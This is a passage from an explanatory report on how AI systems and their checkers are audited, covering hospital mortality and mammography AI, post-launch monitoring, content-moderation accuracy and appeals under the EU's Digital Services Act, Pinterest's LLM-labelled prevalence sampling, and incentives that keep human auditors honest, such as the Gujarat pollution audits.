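Doctors usually agreed with Epic's model when it flagged a patient, but the model missed most of the patients they considered high-risk. Stanford's model found many more of them. Its sensitivity on the cancer wards was 89%, partly because it flagged three-quarters of the patients there. Flagging everyone would have given a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 69%.

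The audit also found a possible problem for Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other". On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged only 2 of the 22 whom doctors considered high-risk, and none of the 13 men among them. The study gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for the model's sensitivity in these men, but an exact interval extends to about 25%, close to the model's 27% for all patients. The data counted some patients more than once, so the evidence is even weaker if any of the 13 were repeat stays by the same man. Lu and colleagues recommend exact intervals for future audits.

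### What the doctors' answers left unknown

None of these figures measures how well the models predict death. In a review of 16 studies cited by Lu and colleagues, the surprise question's sensitivity in predicting actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93%. When Epic's model and a doctor disagreed about a Hispanic patient, the audit couldn't show which was wrong, though Lu and colleagues suspect it was the model.

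Doctors who say they wouldn't be surprised by a patient's death don't necessarily expect it. They might say this of a patient with a 30% risk, although most such patients survive. In primary care, doctors considered 68 patients high-risk, while the model's probabilities added up to about 16 deaths. The doctors were looking two years ahead and the model's predictions covered only one, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model seriously underestimated deaths.

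An earlier test of Stanford's model checked its predictions against actual deaths, not doctors' agreement. Among 5,965 patients, the model's precision was 61%, compared with 80% and 82% in the audit. The patients differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model may well look better when judged by doctors' agreement than by deaths.

The doctors' answers used to audit Stanford's model weren't fully independent of the model either. Its flags were visible in the patients' records, and one of the two cancer doctors occasionally looked at them when answering about rarer cancers.

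Storing the model's old scores could have avoided some of these problems. Epic's model produced new scores every day, but the team couldn't retrieve old ones. With a year of stored scores, the team could have compared them with recorded deaths immediately. A hospital that stores scores from the day it installs a model can make the same comparison after one year, without asking doctors anything.

### Following 106,000 women

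A missed cancer may stay hidden for years, which makes it harder to observe than a death. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much work it takes to find missed cancers. It describes a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The researchers then counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. This follow-up includes women with clear mammograms, so it reduces verification bias without giving them all biopsies.

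Sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval after it. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and AI didn't increase false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

AI increased the number of cancers found at screening by much more than it reduced the number found afterwards. Suppose the group without AI had 100 interval cancers. A sensitivity of 73.8% would mean that radiologists found about 280 others at screening. If the groups were the same size, the AI group had 88 interval cancers (12 fewer) and about 360 cancers found at screening (about 80 more).

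The trial assigned women at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds could show how many would have been found later without AI.

Even a trial of 106,000 women may be too small to confirm a modest fall in interval cancers. If 2 in 1,000 women develop one, each half of the trial would have about 106 cases, and chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 15. A 12% fall would be a difference of only about 13 cases. A trial would need about a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of that size.

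### Work that continues after launch

A system's performance can change after an audit or trial. Scientific American reports that a routine check at the University of Pennsylvania found that the university's mortality model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the covid-19 pandemic. According to the study's lead author, the model failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their care.

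Some checking also continues every day. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews 12 cases in which hospitals used AI for tasks such as writing notes and scheduling. In several, staff regularly had to correct the AI's output. At UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 visits, about nine per visit. But they didn't measure how long the edits took, so the count can't be converted into a cost.

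Cash figures are rare. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic studies of medical AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it. One exception comes from three Taiwanese hospitals, where an AI system drafts nurses' handover notes. Running it cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month and saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours, though nurses still had to check each note. The hospitals save money only if those hours reduce overtime or staffing, or let nurses do other work the hospitals would otherwise have paid for.

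Software bills also leave out the cost of the hospital's own staff. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that offered an AI note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians. Ten people supported it with installation, training and troubleshooting.

AI doesn't always add to the work of checking. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, followed 27 eye clinicians in Germany for 12 months. Some used an AI system that drafts the conclusions of discharge letters, and senior doctors checked the letters from both groups. Wang and Wang report that the AI users wrote more efficiently and that the change in the number of revisions did not differ significantly between the groups. This is encouraging, but the study was small and the clinicians chose whether to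 use the AI. The number of revisions also doesn't include any errors the senior doctors missed.

### The missing list at UW Health

Monitoring can pay for itself by catching unexpected problems. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35% after UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, introduced software that listens to visits and drafts the doctor's notes. Coding accuracy measures how well the diagnosis codes for a visit match the note, and a mismatch can lead an insurer to refuse payment.

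UW Health had simplified its note template to make room for the AI's text, and the new template no longer inserted the list of diagnoses the doctor had entered during the visit. Without this reminder, doctors' notes and codes stopped matching, even though the AI itself hadn't become less accurate. UW Health put the list back and retrained its staff, and accuracy rose to 80%. Testing the AI on stored recordings would probably have missed the problem, because it came from how the software and the template worked together.

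UW Health's cheaper, automatic monitoring also gave no clear warning. It tracked how often clinicians used the AI and how long they spent on notes. Around the time the problem surfaced, use fell by about 7 percentage points and time on notes rose by about 26 minutes a day, but both changes could have been due to chance. People found the cause by reading the records of 797 visits.

Professional coders spent a total of 598 hours checking how well the notes supported the diagnoses, more than five times the average for one setting in the Stanford audit. Afshar and colleagues considered this unsustainable for the planned trial with 66 clinicians, so they built an AI reviewer for the ten most common diagnoses. Its overall scores correlated closely with the coders' scores (0.97), but it found only about two-thirds of the individual codes they had assigned.

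### Monitoring with few labels

UW Health's problem was large enough to notice once people looked, but smaller declines are harder to tell from random variation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after launch.

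Under their proposal, a hospital first compares its current patients with those from before launch. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it tests whether the model has become less accurate, and then looks for the groups of patients most affected. For the accuracy test, the hospital chooses the largest decline it will tolerate and raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that

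accuracy before launch − accuracy now > tolerated decline

A hospital can also test accuracy against a fixed minimum. Suppose it requires a model to be right for at least 85% of patients and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the hospital needs about 340 random checks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If accuracy has fallen to 75%, about 90 checks are enough. Repeating the larger test every month would take more than 4,000 checks a year for one model.

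These checks need labels, meaning the patients' true diagnoses or outcomes, which may be expensive or arrive late. Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to manage with fewer:

- The comparison of patients needs no labels, so a hospital can save them for when something has changed.
- Surrogate labels can stand in for the truth. For example, a hospital could use readmissions within 30 days instead of waiting for those within 90.
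- Active labelling selects the cases that will tell the hospital most about whether performance has changed, much as active sampling does when estimating an error rate.

None of these is a complete solution. Suppose a new treatment halves deaths from a disease. The model would then predict too many deaths, but the comparison of patients might miss this because their records may look the same as before. A surrogate such as the surprise question can also be wrong, and may become less reliable over time. Dolin and colleagues describe label scarcity as an open problem, and their proposal covers only predictive models, not systems that write notes.

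Running many tests causes false alarms. A hospital that runs 20 tests a month, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control the false-alarm risk, but somebody still has to investigate the alarms that remain.

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, consider it unrealistic to establish the truth in every case. They suggest sampling cases in which the radiologist disagreed with the AI, along with known misses and alerts with serious consequences. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it would rarely include a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked, so the hospital would also need to check some cases at random.

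### Which hospitals test their AI?

A model can perform much worse in a new hospital than its developer reported. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance and not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The most recent national testing rates come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems. The table shows how many of those hospitals had tested it on local data.

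| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of their models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Most or all of their models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Most or all, hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Most or all, independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |

These rates probably overstate how many hospitals test AI on their own patients. The survey asked about tests using data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if another hospital in its chain had done the test. The survey also didn't ask how thorough the tests were, so a hospital that checked 20 patients counts the same as one that checked 2,000.

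The rates don't cover generative AI, which has since become more common than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to draft notes from recorded visits.

Chang and colleagues don't explain why independent hospitals test less, but a lack of staff and equipment is a likely reason. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes interviews with 25 health system executives. Of their organizations, 92% evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or similar environment for testing. The executives named limited resources, too little time and a shortage of specialists as leading barriers to adopting AI. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports a 2025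 survey of health system finance leaders, only half of whom had enough resources to introduce AI tools.

Even large health systems may struggle with the most demanding tests. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, Scientific American reports. Califf could be right even though 82% of hospitals had tested a model's accuracy, since a test can be anything from a short pilot to years of patient follow-up.

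A hospital chain can audit more cheaply per hospital because much of an audit costs about the same however many hospitals use the results. Its analysts can write the code once and reuse it at every hospital with the same record system. A rural hospital with fewer than 25 beds would have to pay for all of that work itself and might wait months to see enough patients for a useful sample.

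## What does content moderation show about checking at scale?

A moderation decision is usually much cheaper to check than a diagnosis, but social media platforms make far more decisions than hospitals do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a record to a public database whenever they restrict someone's content or account. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day.

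People check these decisions in different ways, and each way reveals different errors.

| Type of check | What people look at | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | Posts that software or users flagged | How many flagged posts break the rules | Violations that nobody flagged |
| Random sample | Posts drawn by chance from everything people saw | How much violating content people see | Very rare violations, unless the sample is large |
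| Appeal | Decisions that somebody disputes | Individual mistakes | Mistakes that nobody disputes |

Platforms also have to publish accuracy figures for their moderation software.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

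Facebook's software misses almost half of the violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100%, presumably because violations are rare. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean its software catches 3 in every 2,000 violating user posts. YouTube may have made a reporting mistake or used an unusual definition, since its result for ads is near-perfect. Measured sensitivity also depends on how a platform searched for missed violations. If it searched only posts that users had reported, its true sensitivity is probably lower.

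### How much do people still review?

TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. The other 9% still amounts to about 83,000 decisions a day.

Nobody can reliably calculate the share of automated decisions across all eight platforms, because their records are contradictory. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although their transparency reports describe extensive automation. X recorded no automation in nearly all of its decisions, but also recorded making them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

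Even the number of decisions is uncertain. For actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its own rules, its transparency report gives 259 million and the database has 169 million. For YouTube's user posts, the figures are 30 million and 0.17 million. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), a new common format lets outsiders compare the two sources. Because the totals differ, anyone calculating an error rate would first have to decide which one to believe.

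The moderator counts have problems too. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without explaining what they cover. If they all worked on EU content and between them reviewed all of the roughly 78 million actions YouTube took on its own initiative, each would handle about 100 per working day, or one every five minutes. That pace might be feasible, but it would leave no time to look for violations among the posts YouTube left up.

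The work can also make people ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Time magazine reported in 2022 that some people moderating Facebook posts for a contractor in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Two years later, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. The diagnoses are strong evidence of harm, but they don't show how common it is among moderators in general, because everyone diagnosed had joined a lawsuit over their working conditions.

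### How Pinterest measures what people see

Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, uses a random sample to estimate how much violating content its users see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for more than a year. It measures prevalence as a share of views:

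prevalence = views of violating posts ÷ views of all posts

A violating post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few of them. Pinterest instead makes a post's chance of selection proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the software Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. Among posts with the same number of views, one with a score of 0.8 is about 16 times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.05. The constant gives every viewed post some chance of selection. New posts may not have a score yet, so Pinterest gives them a typical one, such as the day's median.

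Next, a large language model labels the sampled posts. For each post, it receives the images or video frames, the title and other text, and a description of the policy. It then decides whether the post breaks the policy and gives a short reason. The risk score affects which posts are sampled, but not how the model labels them.

Pinterest uses people to test the model that labels its posts. Before Pinterest starts measuring a policy area, the model has to do well enough on a set of posts labelled by specialists. Its results also have to come close to those of human reviewers, three of whom vote on each post. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample, and Pinterest retests the model on new posts labelled by specialists. These tests can show whether the model performs worse after it is updated or the policy changes.

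Finally, Pinterest uses inverse-probability weighting to undo the uneven selection. Suppose a sample of 1,000 posts contains 400 with a risk score of 0.8, of which 80 break the rules, and 600 with a score of 0.05, of which 6 do. The raw share of violations is 8.6%. Because selection already favours posts with many views, each post now needs a weight of only 1 ÷ its risk score (ignoring the small constant):

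- violating posts: 80 ÷ 0.8 + 6 ÷ 0.05 = 220
- all posts: 400 ÷ 0.8 + 600 ÷ 0.05 = 12,500

The estimated prevalence is 220 ÷ 12,500, or 1.76%. The 6 low-risk violations contribute more to the estimate than the 80 high-risk ones, because each represents many more views.

Pinterest can use the same sample to compare prevalence between countries, or between search results and the home page, if it records where the views of each sampled post came from.

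### How far to trust the risk scores

In three policy areas, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples chosen using the risk scores as in samples chosen by views alone. Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to test how strongly the scores should influence selection. Multiplying views by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score.

Multiplying by the fourth power of the score, rather than by the score itself, made the interval 2.9 times as wide. Violations then made up 20% of the sample, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of posts because a few violating posts with low scores carried very large weights.

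The simulation also tested the effect of worse scores. In the most severe case, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average. Pinterest can therefore use imperfect software to choose the sample, as long as the labels are right.

### When the labeller is wrong

More posts can't correct a labeller's mistakes. If the model makes the same kinds of mistake on all posts, the measured prevalence is

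sensitivity × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the model wrongly labels as violations. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, the model catches 90% of violations, and its false positive rate is also 0.1%. The measured prevalence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9%, or about 0.19%. This is almost double the true prevalence, although the model is right about 999 of every 1,000 acceptable posts.

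When prevalence is as low as 0.1%, missed violations distort the estimate less than false alarms do. A model that caught only half the violations but raised no false alarms would give an estimate of 0.05%. False alarms can distort the estimate much more, because there are so many acceptable posts to flag by mistake. Pinterest therefore concentrates on reducing false alarms when it writes the model's instructions.

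If Pinterest knows both error rates, it can work backwards to the true figure:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this again gives 0.1%. But people have to check acceptable posts to measure the false positive rate, and measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of these checks.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It corrects it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with people could be mistaken for a real change. Under the first condition, up to about a tenth of the measured violations could be false alarms before a correction is required. When prevalence rises unexpectedly, the model labels the same posts again, and specialists check the ones that affected the estimate most.

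The human reference standard isn't perfect either. In the two policy areas tested, a majority vote of three trained reviewers scored 2.7 and 3.4 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer. A majority vote of three language models scored 0.6 and 1.8 points lower than the single reviewer. Individual models varied more, with sensitivity in one area ranging from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it. Pinterest therefore retests the labeller whenever it changes models.

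### What the measurement costs

Dobi and colleagues report that labelling 1,000 posts with the language model costs about 95% less than having people do it. The model also labels posts about 100 times as fast. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly and can now measure it daily.

Pinterest uses 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day in the three policy areas. At 30 seconds per post, people would need about 1,300 hours a day to produce all 160,000. With this many labels, Pinterest can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence, such as a rise from 0.100% to 0.106%.

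Pinterest uses these labels only to measure prevalence, not to decide which posts to remove. It keeps the prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but not those results.

User reports would have been a cheaper measure, but they correlated only weakly with prevalence. Some users are looking for the content, so they don't report it.

### Fifty million reversals

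Published figures on appeals are easy to misread. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA began to apply. The platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, almost 50 million.

The 30% reversal rate covers only the moderation decisions that users appealed. Suppose platforms make 1 billion decisions, users appeal 10 million, and the platforms reverse 3 million. The known errors are 30% of appealed decisions but only 0.3% of all decisions. The true error rate depends mostly on the 990 million decisions that nobody appealed.

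| Share of unappealed decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions in total | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 million | 0.3% |
| 1% | 12.9 million | 1.3% |
| 5% | 52.5 million | 5.3% |
| 30% | 300 million | 30% |

All four rows have the same reversal rate. They are also accurate only if platforms decide every appeal correctly, which is unlikely. Reviewing 1,000 random unappealed decisions would narrow the range much more than another million appeals would. If 5% of those decisions were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

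The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has until the end of March 2027 to simplify its appeals process and its form for reporting illegal content. Users have needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach that form, and Meta has promised to reduce this to two. If easier appeals attract people with weaker cases, Meta's reversal rate will fall even if its moderation doesn't improve.

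### Disputes without evidence

Users who lose an appeal, or who think a platform should have removed someone else's post, can take the dispute to an outside body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies, which charge the platform regardless of who wins. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, published detailed results in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*.

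| What the user disputed | Cases in which reviewers saw the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| A post that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A post that the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The 59% figure depends as much on who complains as on the platforms. Most of the reviewed cases concerned posts left up, and three organizations that campaign against hate speech and promote diversity in the media submitted more than 1,000 of them. These groups look for violations that platforms have missed, so one would expect a high rate.

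Appeals Centre Europe also issued 7,378 default decisions, which favour the user because the platform didn't supply the content. Counting them as platform mistakes would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. But nobody looked at the content in those cases, so they aren't evidence that the platform made a mistake.

The Centre has the most trouble getting content from platforms when an account has been suspended. Users sent it more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, of which just over 5,000 were within its remit. It received the content in fewer than 150 of those, or less than 3%. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent the user's profile text instead.

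Reviewers can often use the user's link to open a post that a platform has left up, but when the platform has removed a post or suspended an account, it may hold the only copy of the evidence. It could then improve its record by sharing evidence only in cases it expects to win. The report contains no evidence that any platform does this, but the possibility makes the 52% and 35% hard to interpret.

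Adding reviewers doesn't help if a platform doesn't supply the content to be checked. Appeals Centre Europe has more than doubled its review team and cut its average turnaround, which was 65 days in the year to March 2026, by two weeks. But it requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google in the year to September 2026 and received two, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

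Over that year the Centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59%. The mix of disputes may explain part of the rise, so moderation didn't necessarily get worse. From April to September 2026, fraud and scams attracted more eligible disputes than any other policy area. In earlier figures, the Centre overturned 80% of decisions to leave suspected scams up, though that was based on only 45 cases.

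Even a user who wins a dispute may see no change, because the decisions aren't binding. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organizations' disputes, and it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concludes that the system works but depends on clearer law and better cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies.

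### Posts about events on the ground

Most moderation decisions involve judging a post against a rule, but some depend on facts that aren't in the post. Suppose someone posts a video and says it shows a hospital that an army bombed this morning. The moderator can see a damaged building, but may not be able to tell where it is, when it was damaged or who damaged it. A labeller like Pinterest's would have the same problem, since it works from the post and the policy.

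To check a video said to show a war, fact-checkers search for older copies, compare landmarks with maps and satellite images, and contact witnesses or officials. This may take only minutes if the video is from another war, but establishing who fired a missile can take months and may require somebody to visit the site and examine the fragments.

X relies on its users for much of this work. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, and most notes never appear. Meta replaced its fact-checking partners in the United States with a similar system in 2025.

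Agreement between people who usually disagree helps guard against partisan notes, but the volunteers mostly depend on reporters, officials and witnesses to learn what happened. They may therefore have nothing to cite in the first hours, when a post can spread fastest. Bloomberg found in 2023 that notes on false posts about the Israel–Hamas war typically took about seven hours to appear.

A platform can sometimes decide a case without checking whether the claim is true. In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to describe a Russian missile attack on Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe decided against TikTok without needing to check the attack itself, because the altered speech alone broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April.

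## Who pays the checkers, and what makes them report the truth?

The calculations so far mostly assume that checkers look carefully and report what they find, but checkers may have reasons not to. Suppose a company sells an AI system that reads chest scans. If the system is worse than advertised, the company gains from a weak test. An auditor the company hires can save money by testing fewer scans, and has a better chance of getting next year's contract if the result is good. A hospital could pay for a careful test, but every other hospital could then use the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

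### How large must the penalty be?

A false claim stops being profitable when

chance of being checked × penalty > gain from the false claim

If a false claim brings in 1,000 and the penalty is 20,000, checkers must check more than 5% of claims (1,000 ÷ 20,000) to make false claims unprofitable. This assumes that a check always exposes a false claim and that the penalty always follows.

| Situation | Share of claims that must be checked |
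|---|---|
| Penalty of 20,000 | More than 5% |
| Penalty of 20,000, but checks miss half of false claims | More than 10% |
| Penalty of 2,000 | More than 50% |
| Penalty of 800 | No share is enough |

A shortage of checkers therefore doesn't have to lead to dishonesty. In the earlier example, checkers had time to check only 4% of an AI system's claims, but a penalty of more than 25 times the gain would still make false claims unprofitable. However, a small company may be unable to pay such a large penalty, and it would be harsh on anyone who made an honest mistake.

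Targeted inspection weakens deterrence for the claims it rarely checks. If checkers reserve 100 random checks for 9,000 confident claims, each of those claims has a 1.1% chance of being checked, so the penalty for a false claim has to exceed 90 times the gain from making it. Without the reserve, no penalty would deter anyone who knew how to make a false claim look confident.

Deterrence can also undermine itself, because once penalties have made false claims rare, most checks find nothing and look like a waste of money. If the checkers then stop, false claims become profitable again. Somebody therefore has to commit in advance to a rate of checking and keep paying for it even when the checks rarely find a false claim.

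### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep checkers honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about $480 per audit, but it cost about $800 to take the measurements properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably skipping some of them.

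Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
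- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. The table shows how often readings of particulates, an air pollutant, fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

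| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system apparently invented many readings that were just low enough to pass. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, they overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced that overstatement to about 5 points.

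Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the new system didn't get this result by attracting more honest auditors.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and air pollution showed no clear change. J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, summarizes the result in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which doesn't show this difference.

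The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowered the estimate to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had exceeded the limits before.

Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The deterrence condition may explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The pollution board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

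The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant for a good report.

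They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleanup, and that its benefits were about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but needed the court's permission and didn't start until 2015. By 2019 it had introduced the first two, but officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead of having the measurements repeated. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may be why. The 80% fall in false reports came from the full package, so it isn't evidence that the cheaper version works.

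### Would this work for audits of AI?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat. The largest platforms and search engines must have an outside audit every year, and they choose and pay the auditor. The law bars auditors from selling related services to a company they audit in the 12 months before or after the audit, from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and they could lose their licence for a false report.

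DSA auditors look stricter in their overall opinions than in their findings on individual obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among 23 audits, but auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of the individual obligations they assessed, down from 11% a year earlier. The overall opinions also partly reflect the European Commission's work rather than the auditors'. For example, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's open investigations.

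KPMG, itself an audit firm, reads the fall from 11% to 6% as steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, or the auditors may have become easier to satisfy. In Gujarat, it took repeat measurements to tell whether a good result came from a good plant or a lenient auditor. A second team could repeat a random sample of the DSA tests, but KPMG found that some reports don't consistently explain how the auditors tested each obligation, which would make those tests harder to repeat.

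Clinical AI has similar conflicts. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has promoted a network of laboratories to test medical AI. Under its 2024 draft rules, these laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Hospitals could then judge the results more sceptically, but a laboratory that depends on developers for business would still have a reason to please them. Hospitals can also have conflicts. One of the two models in Stanford's audit was Stanford's own.

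Some proposals for AI more generally would create the same problem. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. If developers can choose their certifier, the most lenient one is likely to attract the most customers unless somebody rechecks its work.

A regulator could copy the Gujarat design by collecting fees from AI vendors, assigning auditors at random and paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. This would be easiest where the test has a clear answer, such as whether a model finds the tumours in a set of scans with known diagnoses. The vendor would have to keep the tested version available for the second team, even if it updated the model in the meantime.

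Other audits would be harder to repeat. A DSA auditor has to judge whether a platform has properly assessed the risks it creates, and KPMG notes that auditors interpret this duty subjectively. Two honest auditors may disagree, so a bonus for agreement could reward each for guessing what the other will write. The platform also has to give both auditors the evidence, and platforms have withheld content from outside reviewers.

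Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors with no ties to the company. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could take the same standard measurements, whereas few firms can audit a large AI developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Honest audits would also need penalties to back them up. According to KPMG, the European Commission had opened 15 investigations under the Digital Services Act and concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

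### Paid forest patrols in Peru

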